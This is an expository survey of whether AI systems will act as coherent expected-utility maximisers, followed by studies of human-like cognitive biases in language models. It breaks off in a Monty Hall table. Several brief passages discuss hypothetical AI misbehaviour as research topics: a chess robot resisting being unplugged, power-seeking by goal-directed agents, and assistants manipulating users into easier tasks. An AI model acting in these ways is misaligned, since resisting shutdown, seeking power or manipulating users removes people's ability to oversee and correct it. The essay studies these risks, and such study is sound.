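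A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg. The egg's owner has no preference between the two, so might accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. The owner also has no preference between the album and the egg minus $1, so might accept again. The owner would then have the egg but be $1 poorer, which is worse than having refused both offers.

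Thornley proposes to prevent this with a rule that an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the owner may swap the egg for the album. Having turned down the egg, the owner must then refuse the second offer and keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg. The rule never forces the owner to act against a preference, because the owner did not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent against every money pump that relies on gaps, provided the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

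In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality and proves that it prevents sure losses, even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. The agent compares whole plans, discards any plan that leads to something worse than another plan would, and may follow any of the rest. In the trader's game, the owner has three plans: keep the egg, swap it and keep the album, or make both swaps and end up with the egg minus a dollar. The owner discards the last because keeping the egg is better. If the second swap instead offered the egg plus a dollar, the owner would discard the plan of keeping the egg, make the first swap, and could end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar. An owner following a more cautious rule, to swap only for something strictly better, would refuse the first swap and miss this gain.

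The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has published the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, objects that such rules give weight to options that are no longer available. He holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get. When the trader makes the second offer, the owner can no longer get the egg back without losing a dollar, and so has no reason to refuse. Since the two swaps together are irrational and the second is not, the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires an agent to keep the egg whenever the alternative leads to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. He uses this requirement to build a stronger pump, in which an agent with a gap has to accept a loss rather than merely risk one.

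Thornley replies that Gustafsson's principle is about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is about what systems will do. A developer could build a system that remembers which options it has turned down and acts accordingly, whether or not philosophers consider this rational. Gustafsson also pointed out, correctly, that an agent could escape the money pumps by completing its preferences. But if both methods work, the need to avoid losses does not show that advanced AI will have complete preferences. Thornley's argument seems stronger for predicting AI. The question about rationality is more open, and it matters to anyone who wants to use completeness as a standard.

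A system with gaps in its preferences might also come to behave like a maximiser because each time it follows the rule, it commits itself a little further, and these commitments might add up to complete preferences in practice. Petersen proves that none of the gaps close if no new options appear, and that some always remain if new options do appear. A commenter objected that the agent completes its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan, and then acts like a maximiser. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its preferences did not determine which way it would go. An expected-utility model could therefore predict such a system well after it has committed itself, but not before.

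Developers might want an AI's preferences to have gaps. Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build a system that will not resist being shut down. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an assistant complete preferences within each task but none between tasks, so that it has no reason to manipulate its user into setting easier tasks. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. If somebody succeeds, designers may deliberately give advanced AI incomplete preferences.

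### Whether consistency pays

Even when obeying the axioms would prevent losses, a system may have better uses for the effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and may bring only limited benefits.

The benefits are limited because a flaw does no harm until something exploits it. A trader running a money pump has to discover the circular preference, own the right goods and keep the agent trading. A dishonest trader could more easily lie about the goods, and consistent preferences don't protect an agent against lies, threats or a trader who knows more. Economists have also questioned Omohundro's claims about markets and evolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work suggesting that competitive markets can protect agents who violate expected utility theory, and that evolution can preserve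 such preferences.

Making a system coherent takes computation and effort that developers could have spent on other improvements. Suppose a trading system makes a million trades and falls into the $3 loop once in every thousand, losing $3,000. Checking every trade for consistency would not be worthwhile at one cent per check, or $10,000 in total, but it would be at a tenth of a cent, or $1,000. Omohundro's proviso about expense therefore matters a great deal, and the pressure towards coherence should grow as computation gets cheaper.

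Self-improvement has a less obvious drawback. An agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, might design a successor that ranks A above B and B above C. The successor would sometimes pay to give up C for A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse. The original agent might still build it to avoid larger losses.

Some organisations survive for a long time with circular preferences. If one director of a company ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still let their boards decide by majority vote, perhaps because circular preferences rarely cause trouble or because voting has other advantages. This is weak evidence about AI, because a developer can retrain a model, but a board has no simple way to merge its directors into one mind.

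An AI may also depart from the rational-agent model because of what its developers reward. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training systems to obey absolute constraints, such as a ban on taking more than a very small risk of killing someone. Such systems violate the independence axiom. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one loaded chamber out of 100. He has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it is not, firing will only frighten her. Suppose the constraint allows a 1% risk of killing. If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was in place, he would be forbidden to fire, and if he knew that it was not, he would have no reason to fire. But he does not know, so he should fire, because the risk is small enough and he might save many lives.

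Barrington argues that a system trained this way would face no pressure to become a maximiser. Its developers could penalise it for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. The system would then lose reward if it broke its constraint to get better outcomes. The argument that training removes incoherence assumes that developers reward only outcomes, which they don't have to do.

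Defenders can answer that much of the waste they have in mind can happen without an opponent. The hospital administrator loses lives just by spending badly, and a company will notice if its purchasing system overpays. A commenter on Thornley's essay added that the usual prediction is only that AI will be coherent enough in practice that, for example, people cannot rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down. This prediction is more plausible than the claim that AI will obey every axiom. It supports the baseline as an approximation where mistakes are frequent, serious and easy to correct, but gives little reason to expect coherence elsewhere.

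### Whether any behaviour can count as irrational

Shah and another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, have argued that expected utility theory is compatible with any behaviour. The agent that paid $3 to get A back might care about more than which object it holds. Perhaps it wanted A at the start, C after the first trade, B after the second and A again after the third. More generally, an observer can take everything an agent did, assign a utility of 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, and conclude that the agent maximised its utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this works even for an "agent" that does nothing.

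The same trick makes it hard to say when a money pump has done any harm. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay by Katja Grace, gives the example of a traveller who pays for a series of flights and ends up back at home. The traveller wanted the trip, though the airline might claim to have pumped them for money. Someone who saw only the payments and the final location could not tell whether the traveller had taken a holiday or made a mistake.

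If utility functions can take any form, the theory makes no predictions and cannot identify errors. To make the theory useful, a researcher has to restrict them, for example by assuming that the agent cares only about final outcomes, that its goals are simple, or that it wants what its owner asked for. Each assumption could be wrong, and each requires knowledge of the particular system, which the coherence arguments were supposed to make unnecessary.

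In many tests of AI this is not a serious problem, because the researcher sets the goal. If a prompt instructs a model to win as many points as possible, and the model gives up points when only the wording of the options changes, it has made an error by the task's standard. Someone could justify the choice with a utility function that values certain words, but a model following its instructions should not value them. The rational-agent standard is therefore more reliable when someone has specified the goal than when a researcher infers it from the same choices the standard is supposed to judge.

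Grace defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force could exist even though coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Suppose a system already cares mainly about money and final possessions. The $3 loop frustrates those aims, so if the system changes, it is more likely to stop trading in circles than to start valuing circular trades. The force depends on what the system already cares about. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that the force may not act at all on a system that has no preferences its own choices could frustrate.

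Another way to predict an agent's behaviour is to look for things that would help it achieve almost any goal. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged for this reason. Tarsney examines how much such reasoning can predict about an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are unknown. He finds some truth in the idea that such an agent will tend to seek power. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, because which of two positions is more useful depends on what the agent wants. The prediction becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

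### Limits on computation

An agent may have clear goals and still be unable to work out how to achieve them. Suppose a delivery system must find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about two years. With 25 towns it would need about 10 million years. Clever methods do far better on most maps, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every map.

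Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe work by the economist Modibo Camara, who showed that an agent can compute rational choices efficiently with some simple kinds of utility function, but not with many others. An agent with one of the harder kinds can make choices that come close to maximising its utility, but it will then sometimes violate the axioms. Or it can obey the axioms by following a simpler utility function, but it may then do badly by its original goals. Coherence can therefore conflict with good performance. For example, a delivery company might reasonably prefer a system that usually finds short routes but is sometimes inconsistent to one that consistently finds long routes.

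Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argues that people may not be able to see the flaws of a much more intelligent system, so it will look coherent to them. This is a reasonable defence of the baseline as an approximation, but it probably underestimates what people can detect. Someone who cannot find the shortest route can still notice that one proposed route is longer than another. They can also describe the same problem in two ways and check whether the system gives the same answer.

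In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes these limits into account. Instead of requiring every action to be the best one, bounded optimality requires an agent to run the best program its machine can run. For a machine M and a range of environments E, the best program p is the one that maximises

V(p, M, E),

the expected utility of what happens when M runs p in those environments. The time spent computing affects the result because the world keeps changing while the machine thinks.

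Suppose a van travels at 60 kilometres an hour and has to wait while a program plans its route. A quick program takes one second and finds a route of 110 kilometres. A thorough program takes an hour and finds the shortest route, which is 100 kilometres. The van could drive 60 kilometres in that hour, and the shorter route saves only 10, so the quick program is better on this machine. On a machine 100 times faster, the thorough program takes 36 seconds, in which the van could drive only 0.6 kilometres, so the thorough program is better. The longer route is an error on both machines by the standard of perfect rationality, but only on the faster one by the standard of bounded optimality.

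This idea is close to resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths used to explain human anchoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers have neglected this kind of analysis for AI. They suggest it could keep much of the appeal of expected utility while setting a standard that real systems could meet.

Bounded optimality is a fairer standard than perfect rationality, but it is harder to apply. Nobody can search through every program a large computer could run, so researchers can compare only the programs they have and don't know how well the best one would do. The triviality problem also remains, because someone still has to specify the utility function. Training is also not guaranteed to find the best program, since it can stop at one that is good enough on the training tasks but poor on others.

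Researchers can still test the standard on language models because, like resource rationality, it predicts that errors shrink when an agent has more time and more at stake. If a model kept anchoring on an irrelevant number despite having plenty of time and a large reward for the right answer, limited computation would be a poor explanation. Researchers would then have more reason to look for the cause in the model's training text or in the rewards its developers used.

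## Whether language models err in the same direction as people

If human biases carry over to language models, an anchor or frame that shifts people's answers should shift a model's answers in the same direction. Researchers have tested this on successive generations of models since GPT-3. Anchoring has persisted in most tests, but other biases have faded or, in one recent study, reversed.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2024

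Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of classic psychology problems. It made several human-like errors, according to Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that one of them was the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem.

Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues then tested models on questions with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat and ball problem. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-3 made intuitive errors like those people make, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. However, instruction tuning can also introduce biases that the untuned model lacked, according to work by Itay Itzhak and colleagues that Kraishan cites.

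Malberg and colleagues ran the broadest test of the next generation of models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Each of their 30,000 tests presented a management decision in two versions. In an anchoring test, for example, a marketing manager had to decide what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version asked only for the percentage, and the other first asked whether the manager intended to spend more than 87%. Scores ran from −1 to +1, and a positive score meant that the answer had shifted in the human direction.

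Most of the 30 biases had positive scores. Averaged over the 20 models, framing scored +0.41, anchoring +0.39 and loss aversion +0.33. Only two biases had strongly negative scores. People tend to leave things as they are (status quo bias) and to hold on to losing investments while selling winning ones (the disposition effect), but the models tended towards change in both cases. More capable models were not clearly less biased.

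Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked its answers at random. Its shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, so its average score was about 0. But when the researchers averaged only the size of the shifts, the program scored 0.54, higher than any of the 20 models. An erratic model can therefore look heavily biased when only size is measured, so distinguishing bias from noise requires checking whether the shifts have a consistent direction.

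*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring and framing. The models gave the answer each bias predicts in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Human biases were therefore easy to find in models of this period, but a model with a given bias often gave answers that did not show it.

### Comparisons with people in the same period

Several studies have compared language models with people on the same questions, and some found stronger biases in the models. Omission bias is the best-documented case. After their first experiment, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for a second experiment with 474 people. A third used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate, and had 491 participants according to the preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). The models again preferred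 inaction and leaned towards "no". Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the everyday dilemmas, so the models were not exaggerating an error that people made on those questions.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome. In one of their 218 scenarios, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. They asked models whether to have the friend go ahead in one version, and whether to stop a friend who was about to do it in the other. A model that answers only according to whether it favours killing the deer should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues counted "no" to both as omission bias.

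The rate of apparent omission bias ranged from 6% of scenarios for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Within each family, larger models showed the bias less often, with rates of 49% for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 11% for the one with 70 billion. However, inaction always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish omission bias from the habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues had found. Lee and colleagues also chose scenarios on which a model had given conflicting answers when playing philosophers of different schools. The eight models showed the bias in about 30% of these scenarios, compared with 17% of scenarios picked at random from the full set, so this selection nearly doubled the apparent bias.

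Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first estimated the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot rather than the flight attendant, and their answers were close to the values given by Bayes' rule. The models then read about "Person X", who learned that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, then judged the man more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7, people gave this judgement median ratings of 3 to 4 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1.

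Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because people and models used base rates themselves and then condemned someone else for doing so. People objected less when Person X made the same judgement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models condemned it strongly in every case. In another experiment, Claude gave an average of 15 cents to a Person X who thought the man and woman equally likely to be doctors, and nothing to one who thought the man more likely. GPT-4o gave about the same to both.

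But the charge of hypocrisy fits the models less well than it fits people. When Vitali and Banaji asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery, the models answered exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who has performed it is certainly a doctor, whatever the base rates for men and women. The man and the woman are then equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong by the models' own estimates. People said that some nurses perform surgery, so for them the base rates can matter. The models' low accuracy ratings may therefore be consistent with their beliefs, although this does not explain why they condemned Person X so severely on the other scales.

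Models also respond oddly to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview questions with two possible answers, such as the latitude of a town. They then reported the answer of a second model, which they had invented, along with how often it was right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

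(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to about 90%. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave far too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice.

The same models could also stick to their first answers. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first one, compared with 32.5% when the experimenters had hidden it. People also tend to favour an option because they have already chosen it. But they usually give too little weight to evidence against their own view, which is the opposite of the models' other bias. People could not take exactly the same test, because experimenters cannot make a person forget their first answer.

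### A signed test of newer models

Kraishan gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, to seven models. These were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, and one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from both DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model answered every version of a test ten times at each reasoning setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The signed bias score measures how far the manipulation moves the average answer, as a share of the whole scale:

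s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

where k is +1 if the bias moves people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down. Suppose a budget question has 11 options, and a model's ten answers average 5.0 without an anchor and 6.6 with a high one. People would also move up, so k is +1 and the score is 1.6/10 = +0.16. If a frame that pushes people up a seven-point scale instead moves a model down from 5 to 3, the score is −2/6, or about −0.33. Both examples are close to the averages Kraishan found for those biases.

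| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval | Direction in the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human in all seven |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome is a gain or a loss | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Opposite in all seven |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Opposite in all seven |
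| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Opposite in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Opposite in all seven |
| Availability | Judge by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Opposite in six |

A negative score is still an error, because the manipulation should not affect the answer. Someone who checked only for the human framing effect would miss these models' large shift in the opposite direction. Kraishan suggests that later training may have pushed the models past neutrality, and that the loss-aversion result resembles the choices of an agent that maximises expected value.

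The evidence for the reversals is weaker than it looks in the table. Repeating a question ten times measures a model's answer to that question more precisely, but does not show how the model would answer other questions about the same bias. Kraishan therefore treated the five items as the independent observations. After correction for testing six biases, only anchoring and the reversal of framing remained statistically reliable. On loss aversion, the size of the shift varied so much across the five items that the interval includes zero.

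The framing result also contradicts Malberg and colleagues, whose models all shifted in the human direction on tests from the same collection. The two studies calculate their scores differently, so a move from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale usually counts as 0.5 for Malberg and colleagues and 0.33 for Kraishan, but this cannot turn a positive score into a negative one. Kraishan also tested newer models on far fewer items, and averaged repeated answers where Malberg and colleagues scored single ones.

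Kraishan argues that the choice of items alone would not give all seven models the same sign. This is doubtful, because all seven answered the same five items, and a peculiarity of those items could push every model in the same direction. None of the seven was among Malberg and colleagues' 20 models. Giving GPT-4o Kraishan's 30 items would help show whether the models or the items account for the difference.

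Kraishan's main question was whether longer reasoning reduces bias, as it should if it works like slow deliberation in people. It did not reliably do so. In all four model families, the reasoning version was slightly more biased on average than its counterpart, by 0.031 overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The biases also did not reliably shrink as models used more tokens. When the models did change, they tended to move further from the human direction.

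The range of reasoning lengths was narrow, however. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude used only about 620 on average at that limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model did not keep to the limits and usually used between 1,000 and 1,700. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that reason for much longer. Other studies of anchoring have conflicting results. Jhang cites two in which reasoning models anchored less, and one in which stronger GPT models still anchored when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

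Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring items, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Conjunction errors in GPT-5 and after

The conjunction rule allows a cleaner comparison, because a judgement either breaks it or does not. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, estimated the chances that Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time asking it to answer as one of the original participants.

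| Rule | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" cannot be more likely than A or than B | Broken in 58.5% of judgements | Broken in 18.8% |
| "A or B" cannot be less likely than A or than B | Broken in 57.5% of judgements | Broken in 18.7% |
| The two candidates' chances in one state should add up to 100% | Off by 24.8 percentage points on average | Off by 0.004 points |

GPT-5 still made errors of a human kind, but fewer and milder ones. When people broke the conjunction rule, they rated the combination as more likely than both of its parts 37% of the time, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 presumably had the election results in its training text, but it does not seem to have simply repeated them, because it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won.

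Imannezhad and colleagues also found that GPT-5 runs with more errors on "and" had more errors on "or" (a correlation of 0.97), while the two kinds of error were unrelated in people. They take this as a sign that one mechanism produces both errors in GPT-5. But half of the runs covered one set of three states and half covered another, and the choice of set strongly affected both error rates, which could be enough to explain the correlation.

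Some newer models rarely break the conjunction rule. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time. But when a probability should have kept moving in one direction as a quantity in the question increased, the same models got the direction wrong in 29% to 33% of cases. Avoiding the best-known human error is therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities are coherent in general.

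An experiment from autumn 2026 suggests that a model can follow the conjunction rule in one problem and break it in a similar one. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, gives other software choices and probabilities instead of writing text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave it a classic conjunction problem and a version with a different person, job and activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the new version wrongly all 500 times, with over 94% confidence. On 30 further problems, it was wrong in 54% of responses overall, but always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven. One possible cause is token bias, or dependence on familiar wording.

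Jev's other results were mixed. In a test of anchoring adapted from an experiment on legal professionals, it read the total of two thrown dice and then set a prison sentence for shoplifting. Its sentence was 0.3 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. The professionals' sentences had differed in the same direction, but by about 2.5 months.

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, describing the outcomes as deaths rather than lives saved lowered the share of people choosing the safe option by 50 percentage points. It lowered Jev's share by only 3 points, but it raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points, as the human bias predicts. In a rewritten version of the problem, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. The direction of a framing effect can therefore depend on the story used to test it, so five items are weak evidence that the effect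 has reversed.

Jhang tested several models from the second half of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and status quo bias. Of 45 statistical tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect, in the open model gpt-oss-120b, exceeded the minimum size Jhang had decided would matter. Jhang also found that a model could do arithmetic almost perfectly and still be influenced by irrelevant context. In a follow-up experiment, Jhang asked for several weighted estimates, a technique similar to one that can improve people's guesses. This increased the error on framing problems by about 2 percentage points.

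### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Many of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects showed the same gap when they accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract and then broke it in Linda's case. Jev showed the opposite gap, with a perfect score on the original conjunction problem but no reliable grasp of the rule.

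Bias tests measure performance, which depends on the test conditions. Suppose that people and a model both make some error 40% of the time when they answer at once and 10% of the time after careful thought. If an experimenter hurries the people but lets the model reason, the people will err 40% of the time and the model 10%, even though they perform the same under equal conditions. Unequal conditions can also make a model and people look more alike than they are. Suppose that people break a rule even when they can see their earlier answers, but a model breaks it only when it cannot see its own. If the experimenter shows people their earlier answers and hides the model's, both will break the rule and appear to share a bias.

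To make the conditions more equal, Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the original instructions, which asked for first impressions, and showed it only its last seven questions and answers, roughly as many items as a person can hold in mind. But they left its reasoning at the default "medium" setting, so GPT-5 could still reason before each answer, while people gave quick estimates on a slider. The difference in error rates may therefore partly reflect a difference between deliberation and intuition. The researchers acknowledge not knowing how much the memory limit affected the results. Having GPT-5 play people of different ages, genders and levels of education made little difference.

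Models are also sensitive to details of presentation that most people would barely notice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and the models' moral judgements changed. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements no longer held. Jev went from always wrong to always right on two of the conjunction problems that Imperatrice and colleagues wrote when they reversed the order of the answers. An experimenter who had used only one order would have reported that Jev made the human error on these problems either every time or never.

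Reading the answers can also introduce errors. One of Kraishan's models sometimes replied with a percentage instead of an option number. Kraishan excluded those replies because a program that read "10%" as option 10 would have recorded a large shift that never happened.

How closely the conditions need to match depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that wants to know whether an irrelevant number will change a model's advice should test the model as its doctors will use it, with the same prompts and the same amount of reasoning. It doesn't need a human comparison group. Someone who claims that people and models share a mechanism needs to show that both respond alike to more time, new wording and a different order of options. Few studies so far have varied these conditions for people and models together.

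## Whether errors that look alike have the same causes

A person and a language model that make the same error on one problem may behave differently on the next, unless the error has the same cause in both. Suppose two clocks are both ten minutes slow at noon today, one because someone set it wrongly and the other because it loses ten minutes a day. At noon tomorrow, the first will still be ten minutes slow, but the second will be twenty minutes slow. To find the cause of an error, researchers change something that might produce it and see whether the error changes too.

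### Copying people's choices

The usual explanation of loss aversion in people is that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Yechiam and Tarabeih suspected that models show it instead because they reproduce patterns in training text about people's choices. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024.

Their first experiment used 400 separate sessions and two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The researchers told each model that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and in half the sessions they swapped the names. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. Since the currencies have the same value, the currency of the sure amount should not affect the choice. But when the sure amount was 10, the model followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions,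 taking the sure amount in the currency people preferred but not in the other. It still did so in 17% of sessions when the sure amount was 5, half the value of the lottery.

Following the crowd is not clearly a mistake here, because people might have had some good reason to like Tenits. The second experiment, with another 400 sessions, changed the numbers so that people's choices no longer showed a preference for Tenits. They chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, and 111 over 109, as would anyone who valued the two currencies equally. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before (a standardised effect, Cohen's d, of 0.72), and GPT-4o's written answers always attributed a preference for Tenits to people. However, the researchers had also told the models that people "tend to treat them differently", which gives a reader reason to look for a preference in the examples. They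 did not run the experiment on people, who might have made the same mistake.

The third experiment dealt with loss aversion itself. In 800 sessions, the models read about a fictitious study in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses. Each toss paid $6 on one side and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. In one version most people refused to risk $4 or more, and in the other most accepted losses of up to $6. The models then made the same choices. To estimate each model's loss-aversion coefficient, Yechiam and Tarabeih divided $6 by the largest loss it accepted and by the smallest loss it refused, and took the average. A model that accepted a $3 loss but refused a $4 loss would score

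(6/3 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.75.

Qwen averaged 1.74 after reading about the cautious people and about 0.93 after reading about the bold ones. An agent that accepted every toss except the one that loses money on average would score 0.93, so Qwen chose like an expected-value maximiser after the bold story and like a loss-averse person after the cautious one. GPT-4o's average changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The results were almost the same whether the fictitious study had 10,583 participants or 43.

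Finally, the researchers gave the models real research papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 with the abstract of the review by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 with an abstract that reports almost none. With the full papers, the figures were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's shift was much smaller, from 1.17 to 1.05. A description of a human bias can therefore produce that bias in a model, even when the description calls it a bias. But the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could be interpreted as a request to choose as the people in the paper did.

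If losses hurt a person, reading an abstract is unlikely to change how much they hurt. The models' loss aversion depended heavily on the text in their prompts, so it probably has a different cause from human loss aversion. These experiments changed the prompt, not the training text, so they don't show that models first acquired the bias from psychology papers.

Models don't copy every bias they are shown, either. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on decisions from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Before each decision, the model received a user's message that displayed one of nine biases, a neutral message, or no message. For the nine biases as a whole, the study did not find the pattern that simple copying would produce, in which a message that displays anchoring increases anchoring more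 than other biases. In five models, the biased messages reduced bias slightly compared with neutral ones, perhaps because an obvious bias made the models answer more cautiously. The main exception was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which increased in every model. The study measured only the size of each shift, which erratic answers can inflate. Still, one user's biased message seems to affect a model less than a report of what most people do.

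### Familiar wording

Token bias, the dependence on familiar wording, can also lead a model to the right answer for the wrong reason. Psychology's famous puzzles and their solutions are widely available online, so a model might recognise the Linda problem without being able to apply the conjunction rule elsewhere.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) tested eight models with and without reasoning, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models answered 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems, four times each. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, although many of the counterintuitive ones needed only elementary mathematics. The best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive problems. Accuracy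 was on average more than 20% lower on disguised versions of well-known paradoxes than on the originals, even though the structure was the same. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle despite the disguise.

In one problem, familiarity led models to the wrong answer. In the classic Monty Hall problem, there is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the other two. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The player should switch to the remaining door, because the first pick had only a one in three chance of being right. Most people new to the puzzle think switching makes no difference.

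In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the player wants that sheep and not the car. The host knows which doors hide sheep but cannot tell the two sheep apart. After the player picks a door, the host opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. Imagine 900 such games:

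| Behind the player's door | Games | What the host can reveal | Games in which the host reveals the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valuable sheep | 300 | Only the ordinary sheep | 300 |
| The ordinary sheep | 300 | Only the valuable sheep | 0 |
| The car | 300 | Either sheep, at random | 150 |

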